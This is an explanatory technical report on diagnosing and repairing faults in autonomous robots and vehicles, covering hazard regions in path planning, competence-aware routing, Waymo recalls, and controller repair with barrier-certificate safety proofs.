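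Ordinary health checks would probably miss what went wrong in the car park. *HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes the checks on a full-size autonomous racing car, which look for programs that stop running, missing or bad data, and unsafe commands. The car responds by switching to a more reliable data source, blocking the command or stopping, and a human operator diagnoses the problem further. In the car park, every program was running, images were arriving on time, and driving forward over open ground was a reasonable command.

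A vehicle also cannot directly measure how likely it is to miss something. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) suggest indirect signs of how likely it is to miss pedestrians at a crossing, such as uncertainty estimates from several neural networks run side by side, the weather, the time of day and the vehicle's speed. Some systems also learn to predict where perception will fail. The perception module's own confidence is a poor substitute because neural networks can be overconfident, especially in conditions unlike their training data, according to research cited by Or.

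These signs can justify extra caution, but they cannot reveal a particular missed chain.

### Moving to tell faults apart

Once a robot has detected a fault, it can move in ways that help to isolate it. Thierauf and Scheutz's Fetch robot, which tested its own camera and arm, preferred tests that bear on about half of the remaining explanations, so that either result would rule out many of them.

*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) works with probabilities instead. It is counterfactual because it asks what the perception system would report if a particular fault were present. The method has four steps:

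1. It reduces the camera's output to a few reliability measures, such as how many distinct points the software can find, how many of them stay in the same place from one image to the next, and how sharp the image is.
2. For each possible fault, it predicts the range of values those measures would take, given the robot's position and movement.
3. It compares the predictions with the actual values and updates the probability of each fault.
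4. It chooses the next movement.

The update uses Bayes' rule. If wᵢ is the current probability of fault i, and pᵢ is how likely the observed values would be under that fault, the new probability is wᵢpᵢ divided by the sum of wⱼpⱼ over all faults j.

To choose a movement, the method scores each candidate by how much the values predicted under each fault would differ from those predicted for a healthy system or any other fault. It gives more weight to more likely faults and subtracts a penalty if the movement would take the robot too far off its route.

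Suppose the delivery robot assigns equal probability to a dirty lens and a missed detection. It can test for dirt by turning a few degrees, because dirt on the lens would stay in the same part of the image while the view of the car park shifted. If the software finds a patch that stays still 90% of the time when the lens is dirty and 10% of the time when it is clean (both invented figures), finding one raises the probability of dirt from 50% to 90%.

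The researchers tested the method on a simulated spacecraft photographing an asteroid. They gave the spacecraft three faults: an unwanted spin, a broken lens that filled part of the image with random pixels, and a stretch where extreme lighting hid much of the surface. They built the predictions from 30 sampled examples of each fault. When the faults were severe, every method tested identified them within 0.4 seconds, including one that used simple fixed thresholds. When the faults were mild, only the version that chose its own movements succeeded.

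The method assumes that only one fault is present at a time and that this fault is on the list. A robot with a dirty lens and a stale map would violate the first assumption. A delivery robot also has less freedom to move than a spacecraft, since turning on a pavement can put it in someone's way.

### Would the change have prevented the failure?

Isolation produces a suspect, and the third step tests it. Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, adapt a definition of cause from Halpern and Pearl. Part of a component's behaviour caused a failure if:

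- both the behaviour and the failure actually occurred;
- different behaviour in its place would have avoided the failure, with everything else unchanged;
- replacing only a portion of that behaviour would not have been enough.

The definition concerns what the component does with each input, so nobody has to interpret its weights. Lu and colleagues tried it on a standard problem in which an underpowered car must first roll backwards to gain speed, then reach a hilltop, all within 110 time steps. The neural network controlling the car failed. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 252 cells and treated the controller as a table giving one of 20 power levels for each cell. They tried random replacement tables in a simulator until one got the car to the top, then moved that table's entries back towards the original values wherever the car would still succeed.

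The car reached the top using the final table, which differed from the original in 153 cells. This was probably not the smallest possible repair. The car uses only one cell per time step, so more than 40 of the changes cannot have affected its successful run.

A failed search also suggests that the cause lies elsewhere. If 3,838 random replacements in a row fail, Lu and colleagues can say with 95% confidence that no more than one in a thousand would work. But there are 20²⁵² possible tables, so even one in a thousand could leave a vast number of working repairs untried. The method also needs an exact simulator with no randomness. The researchers repaired the car for a single starting position, so the repaired controller might fail from another.

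The delivery robot's managing system could run a similar test by replaying the approach to the chain with one thing changed each time. It could insert the chain into the description and check whether the simulated robot stops. If the robot stops, the planner and controller are probably sound. The system could then give the perception module a clean image of the same scene. If the module now reports the chain, the dirt caused the failure, but if it still reports open ground, the fault is in the module itself.

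A change can pass this test and still be the wrong repair. A rule that stopped the robot at every car-park entrance would also have prevented the collision. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that counterfactual methods can give weight to downstream effects and include changes that were not needed to avoid the failure.

### From diagnosis to repair

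The managing system still has to turn the diagnosis into a particular kind of repair. *Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, August 2026) describes a design for this step. The system records which condition failed, for example that a plate is not in the region in front of a stove. Fixed rules attach a label naming a type of correction, a separate program proposes the correction, and a verifier checks whether the task now succeeds. If the task still fails, the system can diagnose the problem again, up to a set number of attempts. For the delivery robot, the record might be "obstacle missing from description at car-park entrance" and the label "hazard region".

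The researchers tested part of this on simulated robot-arm tasks. They replayed 2,000 short excerpts from demonstrations, and 261 failed. The proposed corrections fixed 142 of these and the verifier rejected the other 119, so the success rate rose from 86.95% to 94.05%. The rate could not have fallen, because the system did not change excerpts that had succeeded.

The experiment did not test the routing. Every failure received the same type of correction, so nobody knows whether the labels would have led to the right one. The experiment used no real robots, and the corrections changed the positions of objects and joints directly in the simulator. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a robot could carry out those changes, whether the method works on demonstrations that weren't used to develop it, or how much the labels contributed to the result.

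The verifier also had the advantage of reading the true state of the simulated world. A delivery robot lacks that access and would need an independent check.

Verification matters even more when a language model supplies the diagnosis. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) uses a language model to explain driving failures but treats each explanation as a candidate, because it may be incomplete or rely too heavily on the fault label the model was given.

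### What a wrong diagnosis costs

The wider the repair, the more a mistake tends to cost.

| Repair | If the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|
| Hazard region | Robots take a needless detour, and the real fault remains everywhere else |
| Prepared configuration | The robot is slower for no benefit, or relies more on a sensor that is worse at detecting the obstacle |
| Controller change | Every stop changes, perhaps becoming harsher, and the robot still hits obstacles that it does not detect |
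| Retraining | The module may get worse at other things; if the training images are too smeared to show the chain, it may learn to report chains that are not there |
| Redesign | Engineers replace sound parts, lose the test evidence for them, and may keep the fault |

Another advantage of a hazard region is that the robot can add it before finishing the diagnosis. Keeping away from the entrance prevents another collision there whether the cause was a missed detection, a stale map or a late brake. A dirty lens, however, would endanger the robot everywhere it goes, so the robot should check the lens first, even if dirt is not the most likely explanation.

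### When to ask for help

Sometimes no available test can distinguish between the remaining explanations. The Fetch robot could not tell a broken camera from a covered one, so it tried sweeping the lens clear. In another trial the lidar was covered and a sweep did not help, so the robot treated the lidar as broken, ignored its data and drove more slowly. When Thierauf and Scheutz pressed the emergency stop, the robot could not move and every test failed. It then called for a person.

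The robot can make a repair without asking for help, even if it is unsure of the exact fault, when all the remaining explanations lead to the same safe repair. It should ask for help when the explanations lead to different repairs and a wrong choice could hurt someone, when no fault on its list fits the evidence, or when every proposed repair fails verification. It also needs help with physical work it cannot do, such as cleaning its own lens.

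A useful request for help includes the evidence and the explanations the system has not ruled out. In the car park, the robot could back away from the chain, mark the entrance as a hazard region, wait somewhere safe and send its images to the operator. A person could probably tell a dirty lens from a missed chain in a few seconds.

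## Adding hazard regions to the path planner

The delivery robot's mark at the car-park entrance can take three forms. A forbidden polygon is an outline on the map that no route may cross. A raised cost lets routes cross the area but adds a penalty of, say, 300 seconds, so the path planner chooses such a route only if every alternative is worse. The third form stores the probability that the robot will fail to get through, and the planner calculates the penalty from that probability and the cost of a failure.

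A polygon is the easiest form to check, because a technician can see on the map where the robot may not go. But if polygons close every route, the planner can't find a path. With a raised cost, it always finds one, but that path may run into the chain. A stored probability takes the most work to set up, but the robot can revise it as evidence comes in. A polygon makes sense after a collision, which confirms that something is there, while a probability suits places where there is only some evidence of a hazard.

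### How large to make the region

Path planners often treat the robot as a single point at its centre. To keep the whole body clear of an obstacle, engineers enlarge the obstacle by a margin using the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of the margin to every point of the obstacle. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a one-dimensional example in which an obstacle from 2 to 3, with a margin of 1 on each side, becomes a region from 1 to 4. They use the operation, which they note is common in robot motion planning, to mark out the area in which they recheck a controller after a new obstacle appears.

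The margin has to cover the robot's body and the errors in its position. Suppose the robot is 0.6 metres wide and 0.8 metres long, so its corners are 0.5 metres from its centre. Its position estimate could have been 0.3 metres out when it hit the chain, and could be 0.3 metres out in the other direction on its next visit. With another 0.1 metres for steering error, the margin comes to 1.2 metres. A straight chain 4 metres long becomes a region 6.4 metres long and 2.4 metres deep.

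The bumper contact gives the robot the position of one point on the chain but not the chain's length. The robot has to take the width of the entrance from the map, or the hazard region may leave a gap at one end. It should also store the chain and the position error separately from its own dimensions, so that each robot in the fleet can add its own. Otherwise a wider model could clip the chain.

A large margin can also block the robot's path. If the chain hangs at the inner edge of a pavement 2 metres wide, the region covers the first 1.2 metres of that pavement. The robot also has to keep its centre at least 0.7 metres from the kerb (half its width plus the same position and steering errors). That leaves a strip 10 centimetres wide for its centre, and on a slightly narrower pavement the planner would find no way past. The safe remedy is more accurate positioning, because reducing the margin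 alone brings back the risk of hitting the chain.

A hazard region also constrains only the planner. Lv and colleagues point out that a controller never trained to avoid the new region may still steer into it, which is why controllers need their own proofs.

### Predicting a failure before it happens

A robot that draws a hazard polygon only after a collision has to hit each hazard once before it can avoid it. Competence-aware path planning aims to prevent these collisions by estimating in advance where the robot is likely to fail. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2022) built a version that learns from the robot's perception errors.

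Their map is a graph. Each node is a location, and each edge is a one-way link between two locations, with an expected travel time and a probability of getting through. The car-park entrance would therefore be two edges, one in and one out. A chain blocks both, so a robot that marked only the edge in could still hit the chain on its way out.

Designers classify failures by how serious they are, without specifying the causes. Rabiee and colleagues use two classes. Catastrophic failures, such as collisions, end the task even if a person steps in. Non-catastrophic failures leave the robot needing help to continue, for example when it has stopped for an obstacle that isn't there.

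The predictor works in two stages. In the first, which the researchers call introspective perception, a neural network predicts which small patches of the camera image will produce wrong distance estimates. During training, a depth camera supplied the correct distances, so the robot could label its own errors without human help. Any patch with more than a 50% predicted chance of error goes on to the second stage.

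The second stage uses two more networks to estimate whether those errors will make the robot fail. The first takes all the suspect patches in their original positions, with the rest of the image blanked out, and gives a probability for each class of failure. The second takes the patches one at a time. The system accepts the first network's probability only if the second finds at least one patch that could cause the same class of failure. Both networks learned from patches the camera recorded shortly before real failures, which a human operator had logged.

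The split into stages matters because robots fail too rarely to provide many examples. Rabiee and colleagues also trained a single network to predict failures directly from whole images. It did about as well as their system in a familiar environment but much worse in a new one.

The predictor would probably have missed the chain. To catch it, the predictor would have needed training drives that included similar thin objects and a depth camera that measured them correctly. If the depth camera missed a chain as well, the robot would label that patch as free of error. The robot in the experiments also ignored anything less than 15 centimetres high, so a sagging chain might not have counted as an obstacle.

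### Turning predictions into a route

Each prediction changes the robot's belief about the edge. The update uses log-odds, meaning the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of failure:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(q / (1 − q)) − prior log-odds

Here q is the probability of failure the predictor gives for the latest observation, and the prior is the belief before any observation. Each q already includes the prior, so the formula subtracts it to avoid counting it again with each observation.

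Suppose the prior is 0.01, or −4.60 in log-odds, and the robot makes two observations of 0.3, each −0.85 in log-odds. After the first, the log-odds are −4.60 − 0.85 + 4.60 = −0.85, a belief of 0.30. After the second, they are −0.85 − 0.85 + 4.60 = 2.90, a belief of about 0.95. The two observations are strong evidence because 0.3 is 30 times the prior.

That is true only if the observations are independent. If the predictor mistakes a shadow for a hazard on two evenings in a row, the belief still rises to 0.95. A cautious designer would count repeated views of the same object under the same lighting as one observation.

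A collision or a call for help also counts as an observation, with a fixed probability that the designers choose. If they choose 0.9, one bump against the chain raises the belief from 0.01 to 0.9.

The planner then looks for the route with the lowest expected total time, which is a stochastic shortest path problem. Say the entrance takes 60 seconds to cross, recovering from a failure there takes 600 seconds, and a detour takes 120 seconds and never fails. If recovery leaves the robot on the far side, crossing the entrance takes 60 + 600p seconds on average, where p is the probability of failure.

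| Belief that the robot will fail at the entrance | Expected cost of the entrance | Cost of the detour | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 66 seconds | 120 seconds | Entrance |
| 0.10 | 120 seconds | 120 seconds | Either |
| 0.30 | 240 seconds | 120 seconds | Detour |
| 0.95 | 630 seconds | 120 seconds | Detour |

The break-even probability is 0.1, so the first observation of 0.3 is enough to send the robot the other way. The threshold for the entrance follows from the travel times and the recovery cost, so no one sets it directly. If a designer sets the recovery cost too low, the robot will keep trying the chain.

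### How well it worked

Rabiee and colleagues compared their system with a planner that counts past failures on each edge and uses those counts to decide which edges to avoid, so it has to fail on an edge before it learns to avoid it.

In simulation, a car with two cameras attempted 100 navigation tasks in a town it had not seen in training, among obstacles of many shapes and textures. It completed 97 with the new system and 83 with the failure-counting planner. Based on the percentages that Rabiee and colleagues report, the new system had about 3 failures and the other planner about 17. That is an 82% reduction, consistent with their headline claim of more than 80%, so the claim is relative to a planner that already learns from its failures.

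They also drove a Clearpath Husky, a four-wheeled robot, through a 60-square-metre indoor maze and then around a whole floor of a building, where it covered more than 1.5 kilometres.

| Setting | Tasks | Completed with failure prediction | Completed with failure counting | Catastrophic failures avoided (prediction / counting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated town | 100 | 97% | 83% | 93% / 60% |
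| Maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 100% / 60% |
| Building floor | 20 | 100% | 80% | 100% / 55% |

The extra caution added little time. In simulation, the tasks that both planners completed took as long on average as with a planner that knew the true failure probabilities in advance. In the maze, they took 4% longer than that with the new system and 22% longer with the failure-counting planner, which lost time getting stuck.

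The real-robot results are encouraging, but 31 tasks in two indoor spaces are too few to show how often the system would miss a rare failure. The predictor was also less accurate than the completion rates might suggest. When the researchers sent the simulated car along every edge 50 times, the predictor was correct about failures a little over 70% of the time, and its mistakes were mostly on failures whose causes looked very different from those in training. One correct warning keeps the robot off an edge for many later trips, which probably explains how so many tasks succeeded.

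A robot acting without human review can use the prediction as a reason to add caution, but it is a much weaker reason to remove caution, because a low predicted risk may only mean that the cause is unfamiliar.

### Recalls that changed the map

Robotaxi companies have used the same kind of repair on a far larger scale. In at least four recalls, all or part of Waymo's fix, at least temporarily, was to change its maps or restrict where its cars may drive.

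| Recall | What the cars met | Change to the map or area | Lasting remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Utility poles within the roadway | Hard road edges added around poles | The map change and a software update |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads with higher speed limits | Map changes and weather limits | Still in development at the time of filing |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | Freeway driving restricted | Software update and better handling of planned closures |
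| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | Freeway driving limited, then stopped | Still in development at the end of November |

The pole recall shows why a map change can work when perception has failed. Waymo's filing with NHTSA listed four conditions that all had to hold for a collision: the map lacked the road edge, the software gave the pole a low damage score, the pole lay in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear. Adding the road edge to the map removes the first condition, so the car avoids the pole even if the damage score is still too low.

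The map change was slower than the software change, however. All affected cars had the new software by 3 June, but the last did not have the new map until 6 June, 16 days after the crash. Marking one pole is quick, but Waymo had to bring the map up to specification around poles and similar objects generally.

Floods and construction zones are harder to mark because they come and go. Waymo's restrictions after the flood of April 2026 covered 3,791 vehicles. In its acknowledgement letter, NHTSA treated them as an interim remedy and asked for an amended report describing the final one. In May an empty Waymo car in Atlanta still encountered a flooded road that the restrictions did not cover. The car itself stopped, according to the company's statement in CBT News, and Waymo paused service in the city.

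The limits failed more plainly in November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November the company narrowed the cars' scope of operation to avoid such closures, but three more drove into a coned-off construction zone on 9 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the recall filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo tightened the limits over the next two days, and all 4,488 affected vehicles had the interim remedy by 11 November. It then stopped driverless freeway trips across the United States and was still working on a lasting remedy when it announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Nobody was hurt in the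 11 incidents.

The less precisely an operator can locate a hazard, the more ground it has to close. Blocking off a chain takes a few metres, while a construction zone requires closing a stretch of road and having an accurate schedule. The day after the three cars entered the construction zone, Rivers reports, another tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic on a freeway. A fixed region could have covered that moving roadblock only by closing the freeway. Some faults can't be fixed by closing a particular area. After its cars illegally passed stopped school buses, Waymo changed only its software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, since a school bus can stop on almost any street.

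### How a restriction can cause harm

A hazard region only closes paths, but a delivery robot still has to reach its destination, so closing one path means choosing another, which may be worse.

Regions that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Suppose one robot marks a broken paving slab on the north side of a street, and another later marks a skip on the south side. Each region alone leaves one pavement open, but together they leave only the carriageway, so the managing system has to check the map with all the regions applied.

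Even if a safe route remains, the planner may not choose it. In the cost table, the detour never fails. Suppose instead that it runs along a busy road, with a 1% chance of an accident that the designers count as 60,000 seconds. The detour then averages 720 seconds, more than the 630 seconds for an entrance that is almost certainly blocked. A planner that minimizes this average would drive at the chain. Marking the entrance as a forbidden polygon would send the robot onto the road instead. Both choices are bad, so the robot should have the option to wait, and designers need to estimate the risk of the detour as well as that of the place they are closing.

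The freeway ban shifted traffic in the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that Waymo continued to drive on California's surface streets. Those streets have lower speeds but more pedestrians, cyclists and junctions. The ban may well have reduced the total risk, since the cars had repeatedly driven at speed into places where people were working. Confirming that would require comparing the risk per trip on both kinds of road.

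A new region can also trap a robot that is already inside it. If the software treats every point in the region as forbidden, any route out begins with a forbidden step, and the robot may stop on a crossing. With one-way edges, the managing system can close those that lead into the region and keep open those that lead out. This does not help a second robot that is making a delivery in the car park when the first one hits the chain, because the chain physically blocks its way out. The second robot needs a place to wait inside.

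Position errors can put the region in the wrong place. Tall buildings disturb satellite positioning, and a robot whose position is off by ten metres could mark the entrance next door as closed. This would block a good route and leave the chain unmarked while everyone believes the problem is gone. The robot can reduce the risk by anchoring the region to landmarks it recognises, such as the gateposts, and by not adding a region when its position is too uncertain.

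Hazard regions can become outdated, and a planner that learns from its own trips may never correct them. Once the belief about the entrance reaches 0.95, the robot stops going there, so it never sees that someone has taken the chain down. Rabiee and colleagues' update rule may make this worse. Under their rule, the robot uses a camera prediction only when the probability exceeds a small threshold, and they use the same symbol for this threshold and the prior. If the two are equal and there is only one class of failure, camera images can raise the belief but never lower it. A fleet that kept every region would slowly lose routes, and each lost route would push more robots onto the remaining streets.

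Finally, somebody could create a false hazard region on purpose, without breaking into the software. A shopkeeper who dislikes the robots could stretch a string across the pavement for ten minutes, wait for a collision, and remove the string. If the region spreads to the whole fleet, the robots will avoid that pavement for weeks. A more determined person could send false reports over the network to steer the robots onto a particular street. The log-odds formula doesn't protect against this, since two false observations of 0.3 raise the belief as much as two true ones.

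### Rules for adding a region without review

These harms call for limits on the robot's permission, but they do not rule it out. An operator could allow a robot to add a region without human review if all of the following hold:

- **Evidence:** the robot has hit something, has needed help, or has predicted a failure above the break-even probability on separate trips.
- **Size:** the region, including its margin, is no more than ten metres across.
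- **Routes:** with every existing region in force, each robot nearby can still reach a safe waiting place without leaving the operational domain or using a street that the operator has rated as riskier.
- **Exit:** the region stops robots from entering but not from leaving.
- **Number:** the district has no more than a set number of regions that no person has looked at, for example five.
- **Record:** the robot sends the operator its images, its position error and a date for review.

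The limit on the number of regions is the main defence against planted ones. It lets the first robot warn the others at once, but caps how much of a district anyone can close before a person looks at the images.

If the route check fails, adding the region would do more harm than good, but robots should not keep driving at the chain either. The managing system should then hold nearby robots at their waiting places and call a person, much as Waymo paused its service in Atlanta. This works only if robots can always reach a waiting place, and telling them to stop wherever they are is not an adequate substitute. Designers have to choose these places in advance, for example wide stretches of pavement away from doors and crossings, and a robot must not start along an edge unless it can reach a waiting place from there.

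Designers can test much of this before the robots go into service. In a district with 50 kilometres of pavement, a program could place a ten-metre region at every metre and check all 50,000 positions for trapped robots and lost routes. Two regions can be placed in about 1.25 billion ways, and larger sets in far more, so the managing system has to repeat the check each time a robot proposes a new region. The operator also needs measurements from the streets where the robots drive, showing that the margin covers their position errors and that they stay out of the regions.

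### Why removing a region takes stronger evidence

In the example, keeping a hazard region too long adds 60 seconds to each trip, while removing it too soon can lose the robot 600 seconds or cause an injury. Considering time alone, the robot should reopen the entrance only when the chance of a failure there falls below 10%. Lowering the belief from 0.95 to below 0.10 takes more evidence than raising it to 0.95 did. Even if the predictor gave a failure probability of 0.1% on each new visit, the belief would fall to 0.64 after one visit, 0.15 after two and 0.02 after three.

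That arithmetic assumes the predictor is reliable, and the source of the evidence is a bigger problem than the amount. The perception module reported open ground while the chain was there and will report the same after the chain has gone, so a hundred of its reports are no better evidence of the chain's removal than one. The evidence has to come from a source that can show whether the chain is still there, such as a different sensor that has detected similar chains in tests, a photograph that a person has examined, or a call to the owner of the car park.

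Timing also matters. If the owner hangs the chain on half of all evenings, at random, five clear evenings in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If the chain goes up only on Sundays, five clear weekdays are no evidence that the owner has stopped hanging it.

For the same reason, a date on a region should prompt a review, not automatically reopen the area. If nobody responds, the region stays, and someone has to clear the backlog once it reaches the limit on unreviewed regions. Automatic reopening is reasonable when an independent source shows that the cause has passed. For example, a restriction for ice could end once road-temperature sensors have stayed well above freezing for a day. If an obstacle will soon move, such as a parked van, the robot is better off going around it without adding a region. Lv and colleagues similarly leave temporary obstacles to a monitor that intervenes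 when needed, and make lasting changes only for obstacles that stay.

In November, California's regulator set a stricter standard for lifting a restriction than for imposing one. It closed the freeways to driverless Waymo cars within two days of the construction-zone incident and will reopen them only when the company shows that its corrections work, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The regulator had reason to be strict, because Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, after the software update it described to NHTSA, and by October its cars were entering closed lanes again. Waymo said it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which lets it gather evidence while driverless trips remain restricted. A delivery company could do the same at the car park by sending a technician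 to walk beside the robot on several evenings, including a Sunday.

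## Changing the controller with a proof of safety

A hazard region keeps planned paths away from the chain, but the controller may still drive the robot into the chain. Some learned controllers are neural networks that calculate steering and speed directly from the robot's position and velocity. Engineers train such a network among a particular set of obstacles. Adding a hazard region to the map changes neither the network's inputs nor its weights, so the network gives the same commands as before. A learned controller that follows a planned path is less likely to enter a new region, but it can still cut across the region's corner if its training rewarded fast turns in open space.

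The controller may therefore need repair too, but a change that steers the robot around the chain could steer it into something else.

### Repair without proof

*AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method, which starts from simulated runs that became unsafe. For each run, the program finds when the violation began and searches for replacement commands that would have kept the run safe while differing little from the originals. If a car followed another too closely, for example, the new commands might make it brake earlier. The program then retrains the network on the corrected runs.

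Lyu and colleagues tried this on six neural-network controllers, two each for a car's cruise control, an engine's fuel supply and a water tank. They compared three rules for choosing among the possible corrections, which makes 18 combinations. In the best case, the share of safe runs in a separate test rose from 85.4% to 99.6%. But in six of the 18, the repaired controller was less safe than the original. One rule raised the share of safe runs from 84.1% to 96.7% for one cruise controller but cut it from 97.4% to 76.0% for the other.

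Every corrected run was safe, but retraining changes the whole network and can alter its commands in situations that those runs did not cover. Lyu and colleagues meant the tool for engineers, who can test the retrained network and try another rule. A robot that installed the network without testing it might not detect a harmful change until it had an accident.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can rule out such damage for a stated set of dangers. It is a function B that gives a number to every state of the system, where a state might consist of the robot's position and speed. Lv and colleagues use three conditions:

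1. **Start:** B(x) ≤ 0 for every state x in which the system may start.
2. **Separation:** B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. **Step:** B(x′) ≤ λB(x) for every state x that is not unsafe, where x′ is the state one step later and λ is a fixed number from 0 to 1.

The value starts at zero or below, and the third condition means that it stays there. Every unsafe state has a value above zero, so the system never reaches one. This argument covers every possible run from the permitted starting states, including untested ones.

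Suppose a robot drives along a straight lane with a wall at 9 metres, and x is its position. It starts somewhere between 0 and 5 metres. At each step, the controller moves it half of the remaining distance to a stopping point at 8 metres, so x′ = 4 + x/2. The function B(x) = x − 8, with λ = ½, is a barrier certificate:

- at the start, B lies between −8 and −3;
- at the wall and beyond, B is at least 1;
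- after a step, B(x′) = x/2 − 4, which is exactly half of B(x).

Now someone hangs a chain across the lane, which makes the stretch from 6 to 7 metres unsafe. At 6 metres B is −2, so the separation condition fails. The robot can actually enter the unsafe stretch, since a robot that starts at 5 metres moves to 6.5 on its first step. No certificate can therefore prove the current controller safe. If engineers move the stopping point to 5 metres, B(x) = x − 5 meets all three conditions.

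In other cases the controller is safe and only the proof fails. Suppose that, instead of the chain, a hole opens behind the robot, between −2 and −1 metres. The robot never reverses, but x − 8 is negative in the hole, so the old certificate does not prove that the robot avoids it. The repair keeps the controller and replaces the certificate with B(x) = x(x − 8), again with λ = ½. This function is zero or negative from 0 to 8 metres and positive both in the hole and at the wall.

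### Repairing the proof around a new obstacle

For a neural-network controller, the certificate is usually a neural network too, and finding one can take a long time. Lv and colleagues' method keeps the old controller and certificate wherever the new obstacle makes no difference. The method has five steps, and it uses the third and fourth only if the previous step fails.

1. **Draw a box.** The method surrounds the new unsafe set with a box of states. By default, the box extends beyond the obstacle on each side by twice the obstacle's width.
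2. **Repair the certificate alone.** The method takes an existing certificate, shifts and stretches it to fit the box, and recalculates only the weights in its last layer. The three conditions are linear in those weights, so a standard optimisation program can find suitable values if any exist. The program checks a grid of points and demands a margin at each one, large enough to cover whatever could change before the next point.
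3. **Adjust both.** If no such weights exist, the method changes the controller inside the box a little at a time, in the direction that reduces the remaining violations. It recalculates the certificate after each change.
4. **Retrain both inside the box.** This is the last resort, and the controller outside the box still stays the same.
5. **Check the crossings.** Two certificates can each be valid on their own side of the boundary and still fail together, because the robot might leave the box in a state that the old certificate does not cover. The method calculates where the robot can enter and leave, then checks the step condition across the boundary using the least favourable values on each side.

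Lv and colleagues tested the method on four small simulated problems: two textbook control systems, a pendulum, and an underpowered car that has to roll backwards before it can climb a hill. They added five obstacles to each problem, one after another, and all 20 repairs succeeded.

| Last stage that the repair needed | Number of repairs | Time for the whole repair |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate alone | 15 | 11 to 86 seconds |
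| Adjusting both | 3 | 50 to 68 seconds |
| Retraining inside the box | 2 | 322 and 932 seconds |

The median repair time was 29 seconds and the mean was 99 seconds. But the first obstacle in every problem required a change to the controller. The quick repairs came later and could copy an earlier repair and its local controller. When Lv and colleagues started from the original certificate each time, the second and third steps failed on every obstacle for the car and the pendulum. An operator should therefore plan for a slow repair when a robot meets its first new obstacle.

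The alternative to local repair is to retrain the controller and certificate for the whole system. Given two hours per obstacle, retraining worked in only three of the 20 cases. In those three, local repair was 22, 26 and 3.5 times faster, which gives the average of 17.3 that Lv and colleagues report. Retraining's 17 failures are better evidence for local repair than an average over three cases.

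The repaired controllers also performed worse, earning 16.2% less reward on average than the originals after five obstacles. Reward is the score that controllers are trained to increase. Some loss is expected, since going around an obstacle takes effort.

The size of the box also affects the repair. On the third obstacle, boxes at 60% of the default size failed in all four problems, probably because they left too little room to manoeuvre. Boxes at 140% always required a change to the controller, and for the pendulum the retraining took 863 seconds. Lv and colleagues suggest starting with a small box and enlarging it after a failure, so an automatic repair may need several attempts. They ran everything on a 32-core workstation with a graphics card, so a delivery company would probably run the repair in its data centre while the robot waited.

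A safety monitor that overrides the controller near the chain would avoid the wait, because it can act as soon as the robot detects the obstacle. In 200 runs of one textbook problem with three new obstacles, such a monitor overrode the controller 1,354 times, and 97% of the runs succeeded, compared with 100% for the repaired controller. The monitor also used six times as much computing time in total, because it repeated its checks on every run.

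### Repairing a controller that fails verification

A controller can also be unsafe around obstacles that engineers marked from the beginning. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) start with a program that calculates every state the system could reach at each step. The program errs towards including too many states, and the controller passes if none of them is unsafe.

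If a state is unsafe, the bad command may have come several steps earlier. A car one metre from a wall may already be going too fast to stop in time. The repair program first tries other commands at the last step. If none works, it goes back a step and looks for two commands in a row that keep the car safe, then three, and so on. It can also record the states from which no command helps and avoid them in later searches.

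The method works on controllers that divide the possible states into cells and assign one command to each cell. A repair replaces the commands in some cells and leaves the rest unchanged. Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the method returns is safe for the period the method checked, and in some cases for all time. They also prove that the search always ends, though it may not find a repair.

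In a simulated cruise-control task, the method repaired all five controllers, taking 19 seconds on average. It was given only a definition of a collision and one alternative command, full braking. The resulting safety proofs hold indefinitely and cover about 96% of the relevant states from which a collision was avoidable. For comparison, Kresse and colleagues trained controllers for 200,000 further steps towards the safety goal, and none of those controllers was safe in every test. Repairs took longer in a spacecraft-docking task, at 15 to 65 minutes per controller. The least safe of the three docking controllers needed new commands in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

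In the third task, a simulated car steered past two obstacles in 1,000 runs without a collision, but the verification program found a possible collision at the third step. The repair took 42 seconds and changed 39 cells. The tests could have missed a rare failure, because 1,000 runs without a collision only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that the program may instead have overestimated the states the car could reach, in which case the repair was unnecessary but small.

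The method does not prevent an operator from adding a new hazard region to the unsafe states, but Kresse and colleagues did not test this. They ran their repairs before deployment, on systems with few variables, and had to work out separately for each task how to calculate the reachable states.

### Keeping old abilities during retraining

A controller that learns something new may lose an old ability. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) limits how far each weight may move to guard against this. Someone first supplies a rule that labels every action in every state as safe or unsafe for the old task. The method then calculates a range for each weight so that the controller still chooses safe actions with any combination of weights within those ranges. Training proceeds as usual, except that the method moves any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest edge.

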